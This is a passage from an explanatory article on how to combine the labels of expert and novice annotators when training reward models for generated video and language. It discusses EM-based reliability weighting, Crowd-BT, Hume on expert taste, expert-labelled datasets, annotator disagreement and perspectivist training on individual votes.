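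*BayesPath* (2026) offers evidence that the method can find real errors despite this. An AI system labelled several views of each slide of human tissue, and EM estimated the system's confusion matrix without the correct answers. The estimate recovered the system's main errors, such as labelling heart tissue as muscle. The researchers also adjusted the formula so that all the votes on one slide count together as one vote, which guards against treating repeated views as independent evidence. Developers could do the same when they collect several labels from one annotator on the same clip.

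Raykar and colleagues tested how much EM helps when novices outnumber experts. They used 2,115 mammogram regions, which biopsies had shown to be cancerous or harmless, and simulated radiologists of differing skill. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random cancer above a random harmless region. With one expert and seven novices, the EM labels had an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.872 for majority voting. But a classifier trained on the EM labels reached 0.906, compared with 0.884 for one trained on the majority labels, and even one trained on the biopsy results reached only 0.915. The gap between EM and majority voting shrank from 0.095 to 0.022, probably because training averaged out many of the majority's errors. A reward model would average out independent errors in the same way, so weighting annotators may improve the model less than it improves the labels.

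The simulation also favours the method, because the artificial radiologists erred independently and had constant accuracy, as the model assumes. In a second test, four real radiologists labelled 75 breast lesions. EM barely improved the labels, with an AUC of 0.944 against 0.937, while the classifier's AUC rose from 0.828 to 0.879. With so few lesions, both differences are imprecise estimates.

Raykar and colleagues' method also trains the classifier and estimates the annotators' reliability together, so each lesion's probability depends on its measured features as well as its labels. In their simulation with five radiologists, the estimated labels had an AUC of 0.972 with this joint approach, compared with 0.921 when they estimated the labels first and trained the classifier afterwards. The classifier predicts a label for every item, so the method can compare an annotator with it even where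 no one else labelled that item. Developers of reward models often collect only one vote per pair, so they need a substitute like this for a second annotator.

### Difficult items and areas of skill

An annotator who happens to receive harder clips will make more errors than an equally skilled colleague. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, correct for this by giving each item its own parameter:

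P(annotator j labels item i correctly) = σ(α_j β_i)

The number α_j is the annotator's ability, and β_i, which is positive, measures how easy the item is. An expert with α = 2 is right 99.8% of the time on an easy clip with β = 3 and 73% of the time on a hard one with β = 0.5. A novice with α = 0.5 is right 82% of the time on the easy clip and 56% on the hard one. As β approaches zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. An annotator with a negative α is wrong more than half the time.

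The correction makes comparisons between annotators fairer, but it doesn't capture specialised knowledge. The log-odds weight in this model is α_j β_i, so an easier clip raises everybody's weight by the same factor, and the expert's vote counts four times as much as the novice's on every clip. The model therefore cannot represent a clip that is easy for engineers and hard for photographers, such as one in which a cup falls at constant speed.

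Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, let an annotator's accuracy depend on the item itself. Their premise is that people know different parts of a subject, and they report experiments in which accuracy did vary in this way on real tasks. Raykar and colleagues had made the same observation about radiologists, some of whom are especially good at detecting particular kinds of lesion. One way to write the idea is

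p_k(x) = σ(a_k + b_k · x)

where x is a list of the item's measured features and b_k says how annotator k's accuracy changes with each of them. If one feature marks clips with falling objects, an engineer can have a large positive coefficient for it and a photographer a coefficient near zero. The ratio of their weights now changes from clip to clip, which it couldn't do in Whitehill and colleagues' model.

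Other models describe both items and annotators along several hidden dimensions. Welinder and colleagues published an early one in 2010, which Xu and Jurgens list among the models that match annotators' expertise to hidden topics. In this model, each item has a position on every dimension, and each annotator has a noise level, a threshold and a sensitivity to each dimension. Two annotators may then disagree because one makes noisier judgments, one is stricter, or they are sensitive to different dimensions.

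One weight per annotator isn't enough, because a person can be more reliable on one subject than another. Suppose a cinematographer is right 90% of the time about which of two clips has the better composition, judged by the conventions of her trade, but only 60% of the time about which has the more accurate motion. If half the questions concern each subject, her overall accuracy is 75% and her weight is 1.10. Her weight should be 2.20 on composition and 0.41 on motion, so a single weight gives her half the influence she should have on composition and almost three times as much as she should have on motion.

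An engineer with the opposite strengths also has an overall accuracy of 75% and a weight of 1.10. When the two disagree, their votes cancel, and the panel does no better than a coin toss. Overall, it is right 75% of the time, the same as either member alone. With separate weights for the two subjects, it is right 90% of the time, because it follows the cinematographer on composition and the engineer on mechanics. Developers can get most of that gain without an elaborate model. If they ask about composition and motion separately, they can run Dawid and Skene's method once for each question. If they ask only which clip is better, the annotators may also differ in how much they care about each subject, which isn't a difference in accuracy.

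### Weighting votes on preference pairs

Labels such as "plausible" and "faulty" mean the same thing for every clip, but in a preference pair the correct answer depends on the two clips' scores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined annotator reliability with the Bradley–Terry model in a method they call Crowd-BT. Each annotator k has a probability η_k of agreeing with the true preference. The true preference is itself uncertain when the scores are close, so there are two ways to end up voting for A:

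P(k prefers A) = η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A)

The first term covers the case where A is preferable and the annotator says so. The second covers the case where B is preferable but the annotator wrongly reports A.

The value of η_k determines how a vote affects the scores during training. At η_k = 1, the second term vanishes and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so a vote for A raises A's score relative to B's. At 0.75, the vote has half that effect when the scores are equal. At 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so the vote has no effect. Crowd-BT therefore effectively ignores an annotator who clicks at random. At 0, only the second term remains, and a vote for A raises B's score relative to A's. Chen and colleagues intend this for annotators who are malicious or have misread the instructions, but it would also reverse the correct votes of a minority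 whom the method had misjudged.

Other models allow for unequal reliability with the formula σ(β_k(r_A − r_B)), where the noise parameter β_k multiplies the score difference. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests both kinds of model. Chen and colleagues object that an earlier noise model can't distinguish someone who guesses from someone who reliably gives the wrong answer, because its parameter is always positive.

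The two formulas also make different predictions about obvious pairs. The table compares a perfect annotator with two imperfect ones, whose parameters make them equally accurate when the scores differ by 2.

| Gap between the scores | Perfect annotator | Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | Noise parameter, β = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 99% |

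With a noise parameter, even a poor annotator gets obvious pairs right, whereas in Crowd-BT an annotator's accuracy never exceeds η_k, however large the difference in quality between the two items. The noise parameter therefore fits a novice who perceives physical errors faintly and misses the small ones, while Crowd-BT fits someone who sometimes isn't looking or who can't see a certain kind of error at any size.

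The difference affects training most when a vote contradicts what the reward model has already learned. Suppose clip B scores 4 higher than clip A, and an annotator votes for A. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, this vote pulls the scores together with a force of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. With β = 0.71 the force is 0.67, and with η = 0.9 it is 0.12, because Crowd-BT treats the vote as a probable slip. This protects the scores from careless clicks, but it also reduces the influence of an annotator who has noticed something the others missed.

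Chen and colleagues first tested Crowd-BT on simulated annotators, with 100 items and 4,000 votes, and measured the share of item pairs each method ordered correctly. When the average annotator agreed with the true preference 67% of the time, Crowd-BT got 87% of the pairs right and the ordinary model 80%. When the average was 50%, Crowd-BT still got 85%, because it reversed the votes of annotators who were usually wrong, while the ordinary model fell to 54%. At an average of 33%, Crowd-BT got only 11% right when every annotator's reliability was initially set to perfect, because it recovered the order in reverse. Testing each annotator on five gold pairs beforehand raised this to 90%. The ambiguity between an annotator who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 10% of the time is therefore a practical problem, but a few gold pairs per annotator can resolve it.

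Another simulation varied how 4,000 votes were spread across pairs of items. Crowd-BT ordered 79% of item pairs correctly when 200 pairs got 20 votes each, and 96% when 4,000 pairs got one vote each. It estimated the annotators' reliability about equally well in both cases. Each item appeared in many pairs, so the method could compare an annotator's votes with the scores that other people's votes had produced.

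The gain on real data was smaller. For 491 documents with known reading levels, 624 people made 12,728 judgments of which of two passages was harder. At each method's best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.6% for a model with a noise parameter and 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Crowd-BT rated about half of the annotators as perfect, so there were few bad votes to correct. Its 1.6-point gain over Bradley–Terry is close to the 1.5 points by which the best model beat majority voting in Li and colleagues' comparison.

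Reliability estimates can also help decide which annotator labels which pair. Chen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chooses the next pair and the next annotator together. It uses some votes to test annotators on pairs whose answer is already fairly certain, and others to improve the ranking of uncertain pairs. They report that it reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the total labelling cost.

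### Sparse labels and questions without a right answer

More detailed models of annotators need more data from each person. A confusion matrix for K possible labels has K(K − 1) free entries per annotator, or 20 for a five-point scale (*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, 2013). Each annotator in Lin and colleagues' benchmark rated about 13 clips on two to four physical laws, so many of those entries would rest on one or two ratings, or none. Separate matrices for gravity, shadows and liquids would have even fewer ratings per entry.

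The usual remedy is partial pooling, which models annotators' parameters as draws from a common distribution. An annotator's estimate stays close to the average when they have few labels and depends mostly on their own work when they have many. Xu and Jurgens cite research that found this to be the best compromise between treating all annotators alike and treating them as unrelated.

Credentials can give a better starting estimate of an annotator's accuracy than the overall average. Raykar and colleagues' method lets developers set a separate prior for each annotator they have reason to trust. Suppose they set an engineer's prior as if she had answered nine out of ten test questions correctly. If she is then right on 12 of the next 20, her estimated accuracy falls to 21 out of 30, or 70%. The credential helps when she has few labels and matters less as they accumulate.

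Weighting annotators by reliability doesn't help if the question has no right answer. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Learn2Agree*, using an example from medicine. Physiotherapists may disagree about whether people with chronic pain show pain or fear in the way they move. The patients often aren't aware of the behaviour, so their own reports can't settle the disagreement. Wang and colleagues accept that estimating each annotator's distance from the truth may work where a truth exists, but argue that some tasks don't justify assuming one. They therefore train their model to agree with all the annotators as well as it can. When annotators judge which clip is more beautiful, η_k measures only how often an annotator agrees with a ranking that the method built from the panel's own votes.

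## The case for relying on experts

The methods in the previous section all estimate an annotator's skill from votes or test items. People who rely on experts instead choose judges in advance for their training and practice, and don't ask novices about things novices can't see. Someone comparing two clips has to pick one, so a novice who doesn't notice that something falls unrealistically votes on the lighting instead, and the developers record that as a vote on overall quality.

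The strength of this argument depends on how much novices see. Nine independent novices who are each 70% accurate can match an expert who is 90% accurate, as the case for pooling showed. At 60% accuracy it takes about 40 novices, and if they can only guess, no number of them is enough.

### Hume's joint verdict

David Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste" is the best-known philosophical statement of this view. Hume accepted that beauty depends on the observer's response, but denied that everyone's response is an equally good guide. He argued that the standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, fine perception and practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice.

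Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. The bystanders laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom. In the case of the cup clips, the seven novices are like the bystanders, and a frame-by-frame measurement showing that the cup in clip A doesn't accelerate would be like the key.

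The standard objection is that Hume's argument is circular. On his account, good works are the ones that good critics approve, but if we recognise good critics only by their approval of good works, we can't identify either. The usual reply is that we can recognise good critics in other ways, and Hume treated who they are as a question of fact. We can check a person's history to see whether they have practised, hide who made a work to remove one source of prejudice, and test their perception against an answer they can't see. AI developers can similarly conceal which generator made a clip and test annotators on gold items, whose correct labels are already known.

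The reply works well for detecting a feature, but less well for deciding how much it matters. The tasters proved that they could detect leather, but not how much a hint of leather spoils a wine. The three annotators who studied mechanics could likewise prove that they see the faulty fall without showing how much it should count against clip A's warm light. Hume also pointed to works that people have admired for centuries in different countries, but a newly generated clip has no such record.

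### Art experts and AesRM

Some AI developers have begun to replace generalists with specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 generalist annotators, and xAI said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. These decisions suggest that xAI expected more from specialists, but they don't show that specialists' labels produce better reward models.

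For aesthetics, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, describe one of the more detailed attempts. They took about 20,000 prompts and generated four videos for each. Six annotators from art academies then compared the videos on three dimensions, using 15 criteria:

| Dimension | Number of criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Visual aesthetics | 6 | Colour and light |
| Visual fidelity | 4 | Physical behaviour, stable shapes, sharpness |
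| Visual plausibility | 5 | Camera work and richness of detail |

Annotators need training to apply some of the criteria. For example, they have to distinguish Rembrandt lighting, which leaves a triangle of light on one cheek, from split lighting, which puts half the face in shadow. A novice who doesn't know these terms can't tell whether a video follows a prompt that uses one of them.

Two experts judged each pair independently. If they disagreed, a third reviewed it, and the majority decided the label. Han and colleagues don't say in their account of the labelling how often the first two disagreed. This process produced about 19,000 training pairs, each made up of the best and worst video for a prompt, and 2,639 pairs for the AesVideo-Bench benchmark.

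The scheme also has art experts judging physics. For one of the fidelity criteria, they assess whether objects fall naturally and whether their acceleration follows inertia. Art training may help them notice how things move, but they are probably closer to novices than to experts on this criterion.

Even if they noticed the fault in clip A, they might still prefer it. Han and colleagues add up the labels for the three dimensions to get an overall preference. Clip A would win on light and framing but lose on fidelity, so it would beat clip B two to one. Researchers who hire experts still have to decide how much each dimension counts.

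The researchers trained InternVL 3.5 first to recognise basic concepts such as shot composition and then to reproduce the experts' comparisons. The better of their two versions picked the experts' preferred video in 69.4% of the benchmark pairs, compared with 56.2% for the best of four existing aesthetic models. But InternVL 3.5 already scored 59.7% before this training, so the training added about ten percentage points.

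Han and colleagues compare their model with these existing models, but not with a copy trained on novices' labels. The gain could therefore come from the experts' judgment, the detailed criteria, or training on pairs like those in the test. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers could have novices label the same pairs under the same criteria, train a second copy of the model on those labels, and test both copies on new expert labels and on the preferences of ordinary viewers.

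### Robotics annotators and WorldPhy

In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had four annotators with experience in robotics judge about 2,000 generated videos of robots handling objects. The annotators marked the videos as pass or fail on seven criteria, six of them physical. The faults included joints moving beyond their limits, cups rising without being held, and objects falling too quickly or too slowly. Developers use such videos to train robots or to predict what will happen before a robot acts, so errors can have practical consequences.

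Many of these faults are brief or occupy a small part of the picture. Chu and colleagues therefore had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, write an explanation for each fail. When it couldn't explain one, the annotators watched the video again. If they still saw a fault, they described it and noted roughly when it occurred. This check can correct false alarms but not missed faults, because it doesn't send annotators back to the passes.

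The process produced more than 12,000 ratings. A reward model trained on most of them matched the annotators on 73.7% of the 1,400 ratings held out for testing. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched them on 71.1%, and marking everything as a pass would have matched them on 56.4%. On the criterion that includes falling speed, Gemini outperformed the trained model, 69.0% to 65.8%.

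The lead over Gemini also depended on how Chu and colleagues weighted the training. They gave the parts of the model's answers that concerned fails twice the weight of the rest. With equal weights, overall accuracy dropped to 66.8%, below Gemini's, so the expert labels alone were not enough to put the model ahead.

The model did much better than other reward models at predicting which of two videos people preferred. It was right on 39 of 50 pairs from generators represented in its training data and on 38 of 50 from other generators. None of the others got more than 25 right in the first set or 28 in the second. The test didn't include general-purpose models such as Gemini.

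Chu and colleagues don't report a novice control either, and some of the faults they describe take little expertise to spot. In one video, a second apple appears in the robot's hand while the first is still in the bowl. If novices can label such faults as well as roboticists do, developers could reserve the specialists for judging joints and contact forces.

### When experts disagree

Hume's standard requires critics who can reach a joint verdict. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychiatrists could. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages, written as if from people with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists practised for 90 minutes with a shared set of rating scales, then rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential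 harm.

They agreed poorly on all eight. The main measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Ratings differed most for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least for those about ADHD.

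Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the disagreement between psychiatrists A and C was a fixed gap in strictness. C gave a score of 2 to 92% of all responses and to 96% of those that A scored 4, so C's score hardly depended on A's. The researchers instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others systematically gave low ones.

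A fixed gap between two annotators' ratings can make alpha negative even when they agree on every comparison. Suppose one annotator rates half the responses 4 and half 5, while another rates the same two halves 2 and 3. Alpha, calculated from squared differences, is about −0.6. This gap wouldn't affect a reward model trained on preference pairs, because each annotator judges both outputs in a pair by the same standard. Low agreement on ratings can therefore overstate how much annotators disagree on preference pairs. For C, though, nearly every pair would be a tie on boundaries, so C's judgements would add almost nothing.

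Interviews showed why the psychiatrists differed on this factor. C gave high scores only to responses that reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The factor thus combines the question of whether a response says it comes from an AI, which any careful reader can check, with the question of whether it should say so, which is a matter of policy that psychiatric training doesn't settle.

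A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. All three had to imagine the user, and the same response might help one person and harm another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical outlooks, and doubt that further calibration would make the three agree. The case for C's coherence is weaker than they suggest. They say that C saw the most potential harm, because C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors. But they also describe all eight scales as running from 1 for worst to 5 for best, so C's high scores would mean that C saw the least.

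Experts can sometimes settle their disagreements by talking. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists assign a sleep stage to each of 1,920 half-minute recordings. The technologists disagreed on 29% of them. They then discussed 30 of the disputed recordings, chosen by the researchers, and reached agreement on every one, although they were free to declare a case unresolvable. Common causes of disagreement were different zoom settings on the display and recordings that contained more than one stage.

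The agreed answers often differed from the majority vote (kappa was 0.54), so Han and colleagues' rule of calling in a third expert may not give the answer that a discussion would. But people in a discussion may give way to a confident colleague. Discussion also seems more likely to help when experts have misread a signal than when they want different things, as A and C did.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores on a task with more room for opinion. Nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Without any examples, the model exactly matched one expert's scores in 34% of cases and another's in 2%.

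When the researchers added an expert's stated criteria to a description of that person's background, the model's accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. They suggest that much of the experts' judgement is tacit, and that the experts may have rationalised their scores when they wrote down their criteria later. The model also did far worse on innovativeness (4%) than on technical validity (36%), which the researchers attribute to the outside knowledge and value judgements that assessing innovativeness requires.

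These results show how hard it is for one fairly small model to imitate experts, which is only indirect evidence that the experts disagree with each other. Experts also scored some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The number of proposals isn't reported, and the percentages could come from as few as eight scores.

Hume expected even good critics to disagree sometimes, and he blamed neither side when the disagreement came from temperament or from the customs of their age and country. Developers who hire experts therefore still have to choose which ones to follow. But poor agreement among experts is no reason to prefer novices. Novices can agree perfectly if they all miss the same fault, and neither the psychiatrists' study nor the one on business proposals included a novice group.

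### Whose preferences should count

Most people who watch generated video are not experts, so a reward model trained on experts' labels may push a generator towards videos that experts admire but its users like less. Jafari and colleagues raise a similar concern about mental health, where relying on clinicians gives one group the power to define the right answer, even though patients and carers may have their own views of what an AI system should say.

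Han and colleagues' results allow a partial test, because they used three benchmarks of general human preferences as well as their own. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the preferred video, excluding ties on the two general benchmarks that allow them. AesRM-Base gives only verdicts, while AesRM-CoT also writes out its reasoning. VideoAlign is the reward model from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*.

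| Benchmark | Judges' preferences | VideoAlign (visual quality) | AesRM-Base | AesRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AesVideo-Bench | Art experts | 52.9 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | General | 75.3 | 51.6 | 59.7 |
| GenAI-Bench | General | 61.2 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| VideoDPO | General | 51.0 | 58.5 | 57.6 |

AesRM-CoT beats VideoAlign in the average that Han and colleagues report, but that average includes their own benchmark. On the three general benchmarks alone, VideoAlign averages 62.5% and AesRM-CoT 62.0%. VideoAlign has an advantage on VideoGen-RewardBench because the same team produced both. Training on expert labels seems to have made AesRM-CoT much better at predicting experts' choices and about as good as VideoAlign at predicting everyone else's.

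They also used AesRM-CoT to fine-tune a video generator. Experts who compared its videos from before and after the fine-tuning saw an improvement in about 45% of cases, but the researchers didn't report asking ordinary viewers. An older model trained on human ratings of images gave the new videos a slightly higher average score (5.62, up from 5.51). This gives no sign that pleasing experts made the videos worse for other people, but a model's score is weak evidence of what those people would prefer.

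The main reply to the objection is that errors can harm people who don't notice them. If a teacher shows clip A in a lesson on gravity, it will mislead the pupils who can't see what is wrong with the fall. A robot trained on videos in which cups rise without being held may learn to close its gripper in the wrong place. The teacher and the robot's developers want accurate physics, so an expert who corrects the error helps them get what they want. Anyone who doubts the correction can check it by filming a real cup falling.

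The reply is weaker for taste. A viewer who enjoys a clip and never notices its unbalanced colours hasn't obviously lost anything. If poor lighting dulls a scene even for people who can't say why, they should enjoy a better-lit version more, and their own votes would show it. A follower of Hume might answer that with practice viewers would come to prefer the expert's choice and get more pleasure from it. That may be true of some viewers, but it doesn't show that the clip harms them now. The case for relying on experts' taste is stronger when the users are professionals, such as film-makers who need a particular kind of light.

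Even for physics, whether an error matters depends on what the clip is for. A cup that falls at constant speed does no harm in a cartoon, and the animator may have intended it.

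## The case for keeping each annotator's judgement

A physics teacher and a cartoon studio might both use a reward model trained on the cup clips, but they would want it to treat the faulty fall differently. If developers keep only one label per pair, they make that choice for both users before training starts. People who want to keep each annotator's judgement would store every vote with an anonymous identifier, train on the separate votes, and combine them only when somebody knows how the scores will be used.

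### What a single label discards

Suppose the panel of seven novices and three experts judges two new pairs of clips. In the first, all ten annotators prefer clip A. In the second, six novices prefer A, while the seventh novice and all three experts prefer B. A majority vote labels A as better both times, so a reward model trained on those labels learns the same thing from the unanimous vote as from the one in which every expert preferred B.

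The vote share for A distinguishes these pairs: it is 1.0 for the first and 0.6 for the second. But a third pair, in which all three experts and three of the novices prefer A, would also have a vote share of 0.6.

| What developers keep | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Values it can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | A | A | 3, counting a tie |
| Vote share for A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11 |
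| Share among novices / experts | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.86 / 0 | 0.43 / 1.0 | 32 |
| Every annotator's vote | 10 for A | 6 for A, 4 for B, with identifiers | 6 for A, 4 for B, with identifiers | 1,024 |

Discarding the record of who cast each vote can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one clip in each pair is correct, experts pick it 90% of the time, novices pick it 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Someone who knows all this but sees only the share of 0.6 should put the odds at about 6 to 1 that A is correct. Someone who also sees how each annotator voted should put the odds at 96 to 1 for B in the second pair and 486 to 1 for A in the third.

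The general result is the data-processing inequality from information theory. Let V be the full set of votes, L any label computed from V alone, and T whatever the developers want to know, such as which clip falls correctly or which one teachers would choose. Then

I(T; L) ≤ I(T; V)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the votes can compute the label, but nobody who has only the label can recover the votes.

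Developers sometimes lose nothing useful by discarding individual judgements. If the vote is unanimous and they know who was on the panel, they can reconstruct every vote from the share. If a question has a right answer and all annotators are equally reliable and err independently, the vote count is as informative about that answer as the individual votes. Annotator identifiers also make no difference to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, since its loss depends only on how many people chose each clip.

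The inequality concerns the information in the votes, and a model may not learn all of it. When each person has cast only a few votes, a model with separate parameters for every annotator may fit noise, and a pooled label may then train a better model. Keeping every vote also can't preserve disagreement that disappeared before anyone voted. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people mark events in ambiguous videos with and without suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent with each other, but no closer to a human consensus.

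### Why people prefer different answers

Keeping each annotator's judgement would achieve little if most disagreement were carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined whether it is, using two collections of answers written by language models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

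They then read a sample of diverging pairs from each collection and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories in four classes. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can diverge for several reasons.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
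| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and other faults | 14% | 24% |

Experts and novices can disagree about how complex an answer should be without either being wrong. When a prompt asked for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, one answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other just described the thought experiment's absurd consequences. A physicist and a beginner could each prefer the answer written for someone like them. Disagreements about errors are closer to those about the cup clips, because annotators may miss a fault or disagree about how much it matters.

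Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their categories make this plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. Even when two answers differ in length, disagreement over which is better may be partly chance. The evidence would be stronger if the same people consistently preferred shorter answers, but checking this requires the annotator identifiers that aggregation removes.

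Zhang and colleagues tested reward models more directly. They trained Bradley–Terry models and checked whether the gap between two answers' scores was smaller when annotators were strongly divided. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, so the score gap did not help identify divided pairs.

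Training on all the individual votes didn't fix this, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489. In principle, a Bradley–Terry model can learn a small gap for a pair whose votes split six to four. But a small gap is also the right prediction when everyone agrees that two answers are about equally good, so the gap alone doesn't show whether annotators disagreed.

A second type of model, which predicted helpfulness scores, separated the answers in divided pairs almost as widely as in agreed ones. Trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels, it scored the answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Language models used as judges showed a similar pattern on MultiPref, where one picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. Training a generator with such scores would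 therefore push it towards one side's preference about as hard as towards a preference that everyone shares.

### Perspectivism and lived experience

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), Basile, Cabitza and colleagues named the alternative "data perspectivism" and distinguished two forms. In the weak form, developers collect several people's judgements of each item but reduce them to one label, such as by weighted voting or a meeting where experts settle on an answer. In the strong form, developers keep all the labels while they train or test the model. Xu and Jurgens credit a 2023 publication by Cabitza and others with formalising the approach for language tasks.

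Basile and colleagues extend their proposal beyond matters of taste. They place judgements on a range from subjective to objective and argue that none is entirely one or the other. Pathologists who graded ovarian cancer slides, for example, reached a kappa of only 0.25. They also warn that majority voting fails when an item is so complex that most annotators get it wrong and the real experts are a minority, as in the second pair above. For some tasks with low agreement, they suggest weighting annotators to find the most reliable contributions. Perspectivism is therefore compatible with the view that some annotators know more than others.

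Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) develop this point in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* by questioning who counts as an expert. AI developers usually use the term for someone with training in a field or a measurable skill, such as fluency in a language. Fleisig and colleagues argue that lived experience can be expertise too. A member of a community may understand a remark about it that outsiders misread. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people from the communities concerned labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

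They trace part of the problem to two meanings of "bias". If developers define the correct label as the average, anyone far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. That person is not necessarily prejudiced, and an annotator who understands the context better than the others will look biased in this way. The same confusion could affect the three annotators who studied mechanics, whose votes on the cup clips are far from the panel's average.

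The argument shows that developers shouldn't discard an annotator's label merely because most others disagree with it. It doesn't show that annotators with relevant experience are right whenever they disagree with the others. The argument also counts against treating all perspectives equally. Fleisig and colleagues object to averaging because people aren't equally well informed and a model's decisions don't affect them equally.

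Annotators sometimes disagree because they make different assumptions about how developers will use a label. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and others in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to say that the outfit broke the rule than that it had the relevant features. Annotators might similarly agree that the cup in clip A falls incorrectly but disagree about whether to reject the clip, because one imagines it in a physics lesson and another in a cartoon.

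### Training on vote shares and margins

According to Basile and colleagues, the easiest way to use several votes is to repeat each item in the training data once for every vote. For preference pairs, this is the same as training on the vote share as a soft label. The target gap then matches the split, as it did for the seven-to-three vote. It is 0.41 for the six-to-four pair, while for a unanimous pair, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The method needs no identifiers, but it therefore treats the second and third pairs the same. It also needs several votes per pair, because with one vote the share is always 0 or 1.

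Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep one winner per pair but demand a wider gap when the vote is less contested. If k of n annotators choose A, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

and the loss becomes −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser − m). The margin is 1 for a unanimous pair and 0.2 for a split of six to four. To reach the same loss on both pairs, the model must separate the unanimous pair's scores by an extra 0.8. Unlike vote-share training, this method always rewards a wider gap, so the margin only reduces the pressure on contested pairs.

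Padmakumar and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect new human votes for existing data. Instead, they had the language model Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times and used the spread of its answers to set the margin. For a test set of 150 pairs, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer.

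The gain is modest, and both the margins and the test are based on guesses about how people would vote. Ten samples from one language model may show that a choice is close, but they don't come from ten people with different training. If the model fails to detect the fault in clip A, it can return ten identical votes for a pair that would divide experts and novices.

### Modelling separate annotators

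A model can predict each person's label and leave the combining until later. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with a neural network that has a shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. The body learns from everyone's labels, while each head learns only from its own annotator's. For a reward model, the same design could be

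r_k(x) = w_k · h(x)

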